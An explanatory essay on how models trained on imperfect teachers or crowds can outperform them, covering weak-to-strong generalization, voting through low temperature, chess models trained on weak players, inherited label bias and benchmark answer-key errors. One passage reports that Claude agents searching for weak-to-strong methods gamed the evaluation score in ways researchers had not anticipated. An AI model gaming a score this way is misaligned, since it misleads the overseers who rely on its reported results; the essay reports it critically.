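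In nearly every setting, the student outperformed its teacher, a result called "weak-to-strong generalization." On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 predecessor. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost nothing when the teacher was tiny. When students had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%.

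Burns and colleagues improved on this. One method also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did not help in every setting, and it made small students slightly worse.

### Knowledge the student already has

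One explanation is that the student, a large model, already has most of the ability it needs from earlier training on an enormous amount of text. If it can already tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, the teacher's labels only need to show that this is the task, and labels that are right 70% of the time may be enough for that.

Several of Burns and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The largest models could do many of the language tasks almost as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as after full training. The researchers also trained a simple linear formula to read the right answer from the student's internal activity. The formula was right 72% of the time before the student had learned from the weak labels and 78% afterwards, while full training on correct labels reached 82%. So training on the teacher's imperfect labels had made the right answers easier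 to find in the student's internal activity.

The explanation might also account for the poor results on chatbot answers, since ordinary text contains few comparisons of such answers. When Burns and colleagues first let the student read the conversations without people's ratings, its PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

The student might have seen the answers before, because its training text probably included some of the test questions or close variants. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures. The teacher was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the student had learned from images without labels. The student still recovered roughly 40 to 60% of the gap.

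*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) turns this explanation into a mathematical theory. The theory assumes that the strong model already encodes which features matter for the task. It shows how weak labels could draw out that information, but it doesn't provide evidence that real models contain it.

If this is the whole explanation, the student is more accurate than its teacher but not necessarily more accurate than all its sources. It also learned from the text or pictures in its earlier training, which may have contained more information about the task than the teacher had.

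### Errors the student does not copy

The second explanation, which is closer to Goldberg's, is that the student learns the useful part of the teacher's labels more easily than the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though larger models should be better able to copy any pattern.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves, for a simple case, that a student can outperform its teacher for this reason alone. The teacher and student are both linear formulas with the same number of weights and the same training method. The teacher learns from data that is noisy but otherwise correct. The student has no earlier knowledge and learns only from the teacher's answers to new questions.

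Suppose the student has 1,000 weights and only 300 answers to learn from. Many different settings of the weights would fit those answers perfectly, and training produces the one with the smallest weights overall. The student can't fully reproduce the teacher from so few answers, so it loses some of the teacher's knowledge and some of the teacher's noise. If it loses more noise than knowledge, it becomes more accurate than the teacher. With too few answers it learns too little, and with too many it copies the noise as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate how many answers make the student more accurate than the teacher. Depending on the data, this may be any number below the number of weights, a single narrower range, or two separate ranges.

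The improvement can be large in theory. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simple two-layer networks and found conditions in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Under those conditions, cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. They also found conditions in which the student does not improve on its teacher.

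### When the student copies the errors too

Goldberg's formulas could not have learned a psychologist's lapses from any number of ratings, because a weighted sum of 11 test scores cannot represent a bad day. A large neural network is far more flexible, and its teacher is a trained model, which can give the same answer every time it gets the same question. The teacher's mistakes are then consistent, so the student can learn them from enough examples. More labels can therefore make a strong student worse, whereas more ratings improved Goldberg's formulas. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student should imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

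They saw the beginnings of this in their experiments. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even within its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a small image-recognition network. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but can get worse if training goes on too long.

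The theory also seems to apply to large language models. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits those of its teacher's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Suppose two teachers each mislabel 20% of film reviews, one at random and the other by marking every review that contains "not" as hostile. The second teacher's rule is easy to learn, so its student will probably make the same mistakes. The first teacher's mistakes follow no rule, so its student can do much better.

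A teacher can also fail to pass something on because it never learned it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that gaps in what the teacher can represent limit how well the student can perform. The student may even have to discard useful information to match the teacher's labels.

One remedy is to train the student only on labels that are likely to be correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which labels are correct. Once trained, the student can teach the next student.

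Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods. They used a model with half a billion weights to teach one with four billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then spent five more days looking for better methods and recovered 97% on a set of chat data.

The result is less impressive than it looks because correct answers influenced which method the agents kept, even if the student learned only from the weak teacher's labels. Calculating the PGR requires correct answers, and the agents tried many ideas to raise that score. Anthropic acknowledges in a fuller account that the agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".

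We also don't know how well these results carry over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may make weak-to-strong learning look easier than it will be with people. Their student models had not specifically learned to predict a small model's mistakes, and seemed to have trouble imitating them. But a language model spends most of its training predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If people then label its examples, it may copy their errors much more easily.

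## How a model trained on many people can outperform each of them

Suppose five people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right on 16.8% of the questions (0.7 multiplied by itself five times), exactly four on 36.0%, and exactly three on 30.9%. A majority is therefore right on about 84% of the questions, although no member gets more than 70%.

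The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it has two conditions. Everyone must have the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and whether one person is right must be independent of whether the others are. The chance that the majority is right then rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that a majority of 51 voters is right 93% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but that a majority of 1,001 voters is right only 74% of the time if each is right 51% of the time.

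Voters can fail the condition of independence even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing one another. If they have all heard the same lying witness, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more of them won't help.

The online essay *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the whole crowd of writers rather than that of any one writer. Its example is a competition at a country fair in 1906, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds, only nine more than the true weight. A reader replied that this works only where people's errors are random noise, and saw no reason why shared bias couldn't account for most of the error.

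There is another difficulty. A model trained to imitate a crowd doesn't automatically give the crowd's majority answer.

### Sampling and voting

Zhang and colleagues count a model as transcending its sources only if it scores higher than the best of them. The averaged judgments of Goldberg's 29 psychologists would not have met this demanding standard, because they were more accurate than a typical psychologist's but less accurate than the best psychologist's.

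They proved that a perfect imitator cannot meet this standard if it answers by sampling, which means drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Suppose there are *k* sources, each equally likely to have answered any given question in the data. With unlimited data, training gives the model the average of their probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*p*₁(*y* | *x*) + *p*₂(*y* | *x*) + … + *p*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

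If the model samples from this mixture, it in effect picks a source at random for each question and gives that source's answer. Its expected score is the average of the sources' scores, which can't be higher than the best source's score.

Now suppose the model always gives its most likely answer instead. Each of the five people from the beginning has a fixed opinion on every question, and the model has learned exactly how many of them hold each opinion.

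| People who are right | Share of questions | Chance that a sampled answer is right | Is the likeliest answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 36.0% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 30.9% | 60% | Yes |
| 2 | 13.2% | 40% | No |
| 1 | 2.8% | 20% | No |
| 0 | 0.2% | 0% | No |

Across all the questions, an answer sampled from the model is right 70% of the time, the same as each person, while the model's most likely answer is right 84% of the time, the same as a majority vote. The model is the same in both cases, and only the way it picks an answer differs.

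Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one answer has a probability of 60% and the only other has 40%, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and about 98% of the time at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance that the model gives its most likely answer approaches 100%.

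Low temperature doesn't help on questions where the likeliest answer is wrong. If two of the five people are right and the other three give the same wrong answer, a sampling model gives the right answer 40% of the time, while a voting model never does. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature lifts a model above its best source only if always choosing the likeliest answer would do so.

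A vote can succeed even when every source usually gets the answer wrong. For example, suppose that in the same chess position, one player chooses a bad rook move 55% of the time and another chooses a bad bishop move 55% of the time, but both otherwise play the best move. A model trained equally on both would give the best move a probability of 45% and each bad move 27.5%, so if it always chose the most likely move, it would play the best one every time. A single source is enough if its errors are random, as with the model of one expert, because the right answer can still be its most common answer.

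### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, each with 50 million weights, on games from the chess server Lichess. They limited the training games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another, and 1500 for the third. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

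The models received each game as a line of text listing the moves and the result. They did not receive the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board, so they had to play with only the moves to go on. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three weaker levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers had rated the three levels by having Stockfish play programs that imitate people.

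At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about the 1500 level. The theory predicts that they would not outperform their sources at higher temperatures, and they did not. The model capped at 1500 played at about the level of its best sources.

An earlier program, Maia 1, had shown signs of this result. It learned to predict the moves of players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet regularly reached about 1500 on Lichess. Zhang and colleagues say Maia 1 was the main inspiration for their study.

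To see where the improvement came from, they analyzed 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at low temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move the model made, they sampled 100 alternatives from it at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised the estimated chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in many positions but more than 5 points in some.

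This pattern fits the idea of a vote. A weak player may play sensible moves for most of a game and then leave a queen where the opponent can take it. Other weak players make similar blunders in different positions, so in any one position most of them avoid the blunder. The vote removes these rare blunders but otherwise changes little. Lowering the temperature only raised how often the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%.

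Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed to improve because the players it learned from were too alike. They suggest that players rated 1000 resemble 1500-rated players who make extra random mistakes, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random mistakes. Better players make fewer random blunders and are more often limited by something none of them understands. To check this explanation, the researchers measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. In a separate simulation, a simple model trained on five artificial labellers outperformed the best of them when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low.

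The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models, and the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames because most middlegame positions occur only once. A simpler explanation is that all three models ended up near 1500 because that may be about as well as a network of this size can play blindfold after learning from games at these levels. Training larger models on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

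Zhang and colleagues cautioned that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that a human expert could not.

### Why scattered mistakes matter

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which shares three of its four authors with the chess study, describes three ways an imitator can outperform its sources: voting, drawing on whichever source knows the subject, and combining facts that no single source has all of. The experiments use invented facts so the researchers know exactly what each source got right.

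The experiment used a network of about 25,000 people, places and other things, joined by 54,500 facts such as who governs a country or where somebody died. The network had the structure of a real database but made-up names, so that a language model could not have learned the facts before. Simulated experts then wrote short paragraphs about the things in the network, and a language model learned to predict what they wrote.

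In the test of voting, each expert knew a random selection of the facts, and the selections were all the same size. The researchers gave each expert false beliefs in place of the other facts by replacing one of the two names in each fact with another of the same kind, such as one country with another. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

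The most common answer can be right even when most experts are wrong, if their errors are spread across many wrong answers. Suppose 100 experts are asked "Who governs this country?", each is right 20% of the time, and there are 50 equally tempting wrong names. About 20 experts will give the right name, and each wrong name will get one or two votes on average, so the right name wins easily. On a yes-or-no question, there is only one wrong answer, so about 80 experts would give it and the right answer would lose.

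List and Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for votes with several options. If each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one, the right option's chance of coming first approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, even if fewer than half of them choose it. In one of their examples, each voter has a 35% chance of choosing the right option, a 20% chance of choosing one wrong option and a 15% chance of choosing each of three others. The right option comes first 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

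The number of sources matters for the same reason. With only five experts who are each right 20% of the time, two or more agree on the right answer for just 26% of the questions. On the rest, the right answer gets at most one vote, so counting votes can't distinguish it from a wrong answer that also gets one.

The experiment is unusually favourable to voting because its swaps are random. Real people don't choose their wrong answers at random. Many would name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and hardly any would name Darwin.

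### Drawing on whoever knows the subject

A model can avoid some common mistakes if the people who make them write less about the subject than the people who know better. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 20% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 55%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own subject, a model that gives answers as often as they appear in that text will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%, of the time on both subjects.

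This model outperforms both of its sources without voting. The proof about sampling doesn't apply here because it requires every source to be equally likely to answer every question. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote half of the text on both subjects, the model would be back at 55%.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* gives a condition for two sources, *a* and *b*:

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)] > 0

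Here *r* is how well a source does on a question, *g* is the source's share of the text on that question, and E is the average over the test. The condition means that, on the whole, the source that does better on a question has also written more about it. A sampling model can't outperform both sources unless this holds.

The experiment divided the invented facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert different levels of knowledge in each. Overall, an expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in the other. The researchers also varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew. An expert who was right about a share *s* of a subject wrote down each fact in it with probability

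*αs* + (1 − *α*)

If *α* is 1, an expert who knows 90% of a subject's facts covers 90% of them in writing, and one who knows 1% covers 1%. If *α* is 0.8, the first covers 92% and the second 21%. The model came close to a perfect score when it had enough experts who kept to their own subjects, even though each expert knew only a hundredth of the facts. Its accuracy fell as experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

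The researchers present this route as the answer to misconceptions that most non-experts share. However, the false beliefs again came from random swaps, so the experiment did not test a popular misconception.

Sometimes a model also receives a direct clue about how good a source is. Maia-2, a successor to Maia 1, predicts the moves of players at many levels from the position and the player's rating. For the same position, raising the rating may change its prediction from a blunder to the best move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions where this happens and studied what the model does when it predicts the blunder.

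The researchers first checked whether the model still recognised what was going on in the position. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, with little difference between the lowest and highest ratings. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move and contains 8% of the model's weights. For ratings below 1200, the model then chose the best move in 83% of positions, up from 14%.

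So the model mostly still contained the information needed for the best move when it was imitating a weak player. This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress who plays a man less competent than herself. It doesn't show that Maia-2 outperforms its best sources, because Maia-2 learned from strong players as well as weak ones. Jiao and colleagues also chose positions in which it already found the best move when given a high rating.

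### Combining facts that no single source holds

In the remaining route, the model combines facts from different people to reach an answer that nobody in the data knows. For example, one person knows who wrote a film's screenplay, and another knows which award that writer received. Neither can say which award the film's writer received, but a model that has learned from both might be able to.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* tested this by giving each simulated expert a single subject and no false beliefs. A model with a billion weights was trained on six million paragraphs of single facts. Its training also included up to 80,000 examples of two-step facts, to demonstrate the form of two-step questions. Both steps in each example belonged to the same expert's subject, while the test used two-step questions whose steps belonged to different experts.

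The researchers had reason to expect success. A model that memorised every two-step example would have to store 80,000 answers, while one that looked up one fact and then another would need only the 54,500 single facts and a way of combining them. If training favours the simpler solution, it should favour combining facts, which also works on questions no expert could answer.

The model was only partly successful, answering 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for always naming the most common answer of the right type. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them. Rewording the single facts several ways raised the score to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

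Letting the model write down the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before the award, helped much more and raised its score to more than 60%. Writing out the step splits a question that nobody could answer into two parts, each of which somebody could answer, and the model only has to draw on the right source for each part.

A model can have more trouble if its sources never show a skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a chess model that was never trained to predict replies to check, an attack on the king that the rules require a player to address. The model had a good grasp of the rest of chess, but when in check it put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for a normally trained model.

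That grasp did make the rule much quicker to learn. When the researchers put the missing replies back into training, the model needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model would have needed to shift a third of the probability away from moves that ignore check. But learning to answer one kind of check didn't help with blocking others. Another model was trained on about 3,000 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block by putting a piece in the way. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for new knight checks, but fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, in positions where the only legal reply was to block.

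*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses "computation beyond interpolation" to mean working out a rule absent from the training data, instead of filling the gaps between examples. It reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle do this, and can even write the rule in symbols, if the data consist of the rule's consequences. It cautions that ordinary text is noisier and follows less strict rules. If the pattern carries over to such text, a model would mostly fill gaps in a subject until it reached a certain level of competence, and only then begin to find rules that nobody had written down.

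### From chess and invented facts to large language models

Researchers can't repeat these experiments exactly with a large language model, because it learns from millions of writers whose individual scores are unknown. They can still test parts of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion weights, questions about passages from Wikipedia. The models did better at low temperatures, which fits the idea that choosing likely answers removes errors. But the test did not compare the models with the people they had learned from, so it can't show whether the models outperformed any of them.

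Voting is also less straightforward in ordinary language than in chess. A language model generates one word or part of a word at a time, and choosing the likeliest next word may not lead to the likeliest answer. Suppose that, when asked for a sum, 25% of writers write "12", 20% write "twelve", and 30% write "13". The most common answer is 12, given by 45% of writers, but a model that picks the most common wording will output "13".

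One way around this is to ask the model many times and count its answers, grouping those that differ only in wording. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares this method with a vote among several independently trained models. In its analysis, the decisive condition is that the models' errors are uncorrelated, which is also Condorcet's condition. Asking one model a hundred times removes its random slips but not a mistake it makes every time.

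A vote among models has also helped with forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined several models' forecasts on 94 questions whose outcomes became known after the models' training data ended. Two trained methods of combining them were more accurate than any single model. The gain came from differences in the models' patterns of error, not from giving more weight to the better models. A prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, was still more accurate, even when the researchers used its odds from the date each model's training data ended.

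Those studies combine the answers of finished models. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) examines training itself. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a solution containing a random error. A vote on any one problem would be a tie, so a model could favour the correct solution only by learning something from the other problems.

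He measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the errors that could have appeared. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest model in this test, with 86 million weights, scored 59%, and the three smaller ones scored below 50%. The largest model's score was 78% when the correct solution was compared only with the one error that had appeared with the problem, because the model spread much of the remaining probability over other possible errors. The right answer can come first more easily when errors are scattered, as in List and Goodin's theorem.

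The preference was modest, and it did not appear when all the errors in this test followed the same false rule. The kind of error also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models tolerated many isolated mistakes in worked solutions, such as a single miscalculation, but were very sensitive to even a few errors that spoiled every later step.

It is less clear whether a model trained on ordinary text comes to favour what is true or what merely sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested this by showing models obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only what sounds plausible would do badly. As training went on, the models switched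 back and forth between favouring what was true and what sounded true, rather than improving steadily.

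## Errors in data that learning repeats or amplifies

Suppose 60% of the sources in a data set give the same wrong answer to a question and the other 40% give the right one. A model that has learned these proportions and always outputs the most common answer will get the question wrong every time.

More data of the same kind only makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 11 people chosen at random from this population answer the question, there is a 25% chance that most of them are right. With 101 people, the chance is about 2%.

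A shared error can come from a popular false belief. It can also come from a decision about what to record, whom to include or how to label the examples, even if everyone involved was careful.

### Cost recorded in place of need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health problems. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial system with the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The system gave each patient a risk score, put forward the top 3% automatically, and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors for a decision.

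At the cutoff score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

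The system did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, since sicker people usually cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poor transport, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. A model that predicted these costs perfectly would still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

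To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's records, changing only the outcome each one predicted. When the outcome was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The hospital's doctors could overrule the scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

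The researchers found the bias because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. Neither more data nor a check of the system's predictions against actual costs would have revealed it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a measure. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84%.

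*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's analysis extends the finding to other places, though not to other products. But the industry usually predicted cost, so similar systems may well have had the same problem.

### Past decisions as a guide to future ones

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes software that a team at Amazon built from 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters article relies on five people who knew about the project. The team trained 500 models, for different jobs and locations, using résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike when rating applicants for technical jobs.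 It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon changed the software to ignore these terms, but other words could still disadvantage women. One of the people told Dastin that the system favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

A made-up example shows how a model can learn a bias through a harmless word. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally able women apply for a job, and recruiters hire 10% of the men and 5% of the women. Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women write "executed" on their résumés. Of the 520 applicants who use the word, the recruiters hire 50, or 9.6%. Of the 480 who don't, they hire 40, or 8.3%. A model trained to predict these decisions will favour "executed", even though the word has nothing to do with ability and the training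 data doesn't include applicants' sex.

The Amazon case is weaker evidence than the hospital study because nobody published the system's error rates. Dastin also doesn't say what outcome the models learned to predict, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from recruiters' past choices and how much from the shortage of female applicants. The system also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

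Another ten years of similar résumés would probably have taught the models the same preferences. Records of how well people did after they were hired would be better, but they leave out everyone the company rejected, and managers' ratings can be biased too. But the team could have exposed the obvious faults with a simple outside check, such as scoring the same résumé twice, once with "women's chess club captain" and once with "chess club captain".

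### Groups and situations that the data leave out

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of ImageNet, whose pictures came from a photo-sharing site and often show crabs on dinner plates. The labels can all be correct, but a model may learn to recognize a crab by the plate. The magazine also describes a set of chest scans in which tuberculosis is most common in those from poorer countries, where the machines tend to be older. These machines leave slight traces in the image, and models learn to treat the traces as signs of the disease.

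A high average score can hide such a gap. If a model is right about 95% of the people in a group that makes up 98% of a test, but only 60% of the people in the other 2%, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. Raising accuracy for the small group to 95% would add only 0.7 percentage points, so a developer who watches only the average has little reason to try.

Language models have the same trouble with missing words. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. Models made larger errors when words that were frequent in the test texts were rare or absent in training, and no training set covered all the words. The set of ordinary web pages covered the most words but did not produce the best models, so coverage alone was not enough.

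*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models that predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks were less accurate for people of lower socioeconomic status. This may be because the training data represented these people poorly, but their records may also be less complete, or their illnesses harder to predict.

More photographs from the same site would mostly show more crabs on plates. Olga Russakovsky, a Princeton computer scientist, told the magazine that copying the few good examples does not help much. Developers can sometimes make the missing examples. If hats and sunglasses nearly always appear together in the data, for instance, developers can add artificial pictures of faces with only one of the two. But they must already know what is missing. Testing the model on scans from another hospital's machines,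 or on crabs photographed on a beach, can reveal a gap nobody suspected.

### Wrong labels that do little harm

Random labelling errors can do surprisingly little damage. If someone randomly relabels 30% of the 7s in a set of handwritten digits as other digits, 70% of the 7s will still have the right label, and each of the nine wrong labels will appear on only about 3%. As with film reviews mislabelled at random, the errors follow no rule that a model could learn.

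In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved a strong version of this for a simple yes-or-no classifier. With unlimited data, random label errors do no harm as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. If more than half are wrong, as in the example of the 60% of sources, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. With limited data, random errors reduce accuracy somewhat, but more labels of the same quality make up for the loss.

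When labelling errors follow a pattern, a model can learn the pattern. If labellers tend to call women in lab coats nurses and men in lab coats doctors, the model can pick up that rule from the pictures, and more labels from the same people will only reinforce it. Asking the women what their jobs were would show that the labels were wrong.

### Tests that mark the better answer wrong

Errors in a test's answer key, like those in FrontierMath, can hide that a model has surpassed its labellers. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%, while one that has learned to give the labellers' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%.

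*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Correcting or removing those errors did not change the models' ranking. A 3% error rate in the labels matters little when the best model is wrong 20% of the time, but it can account for most of the best models' apparent mistakes when they are wrong only 5% of the time.

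In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 model answers that had been marked wrong on three physics tests, and blamed the test or its grading software in 148 cases. On a fourth test, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the experts removed bad questions and corrected the grading, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79% and Claude Fable 5's from 47% to 76%. Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can make a model look too good, because it misses cases where the model's answer and the answer key contain the same mistake.

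*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can tell which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether a "bank" is beside a river or holds money. When human reviewers changed 211 of the published labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5. The model had given the better answer on most of the items that the original labellers got wrong. If it had simply memorised the published labels, its score should have fallen. The reviewers used models to help decide which labels to check, so the 211 are not a random sample of the labellers' mistakes.

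Other audits rely on AI for the judgement itself. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer key for 612 medical exam questions. A second reviewer then tried to defend the key against each objection, and 125 objections survived. Removing those questions raised the scores of all 12 models by two or three percentage points and barely changed their ranking. On 94 questions, no model's answer matched the key, but at least eight models gave the same answer. The reviewers rejected the key for 59 of these. On the other 35, the models may have shared a mistake.

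AI reviewers also disagree about how bad a label must be to count as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test in which models choose the better of two chatbot replies. One AI judge confirmed 191 errors in the human labels, but all three judges agreed on only 38. Chatbot models disagreed with the human label in 73% to 83% of the 191 cases, and in 87% to 95% of the 38. The test therefore seems to have penalised models for choosing the better reply, although the judges and the chatbots may also agree because they learned from similar data.

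Even programming tests, which are supposed to be more objective because a computer runs the code and checks the result, can contain errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. A popular replacement was no better, with tasks that were often too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

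Errors also spread from one test to the next because test builders often reuse labels from older tests without checking them, as Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Land also found that a model's success is suspicious if its answers match many wrong labels. One leading model for rating chatbot answers matched 78% of the labels identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the test, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that test.

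A longer test by the same labellers would contain the same proportion of errors. Finding the errors takes less work if independent experts rework the questions on which several strong models give the same answer but the answer key gives a different one. Experts should also check a sample of the questions on which the models match the key, or they will miss the mistakes that models and labellers share.

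### Models trained on the output of earlier models

As people publish more text and pictures made by AI, later models learn from the output of earlier ones. Developers also produce such material, called synthetic data, specifically for training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned of "model collapse", in which models trained this way gradually come to reflect the original data less accurately.

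When each model learns from the output of the one before it, rare cases disappear first. Suppose one writer in 1,000 gives a certain answer, and a model learns this proportion perfectly. If the model then writes 1,000 answers as training data for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them will be the rare one. In that case, the successor can't learn the rare answer, and neither can any later model in the chain.

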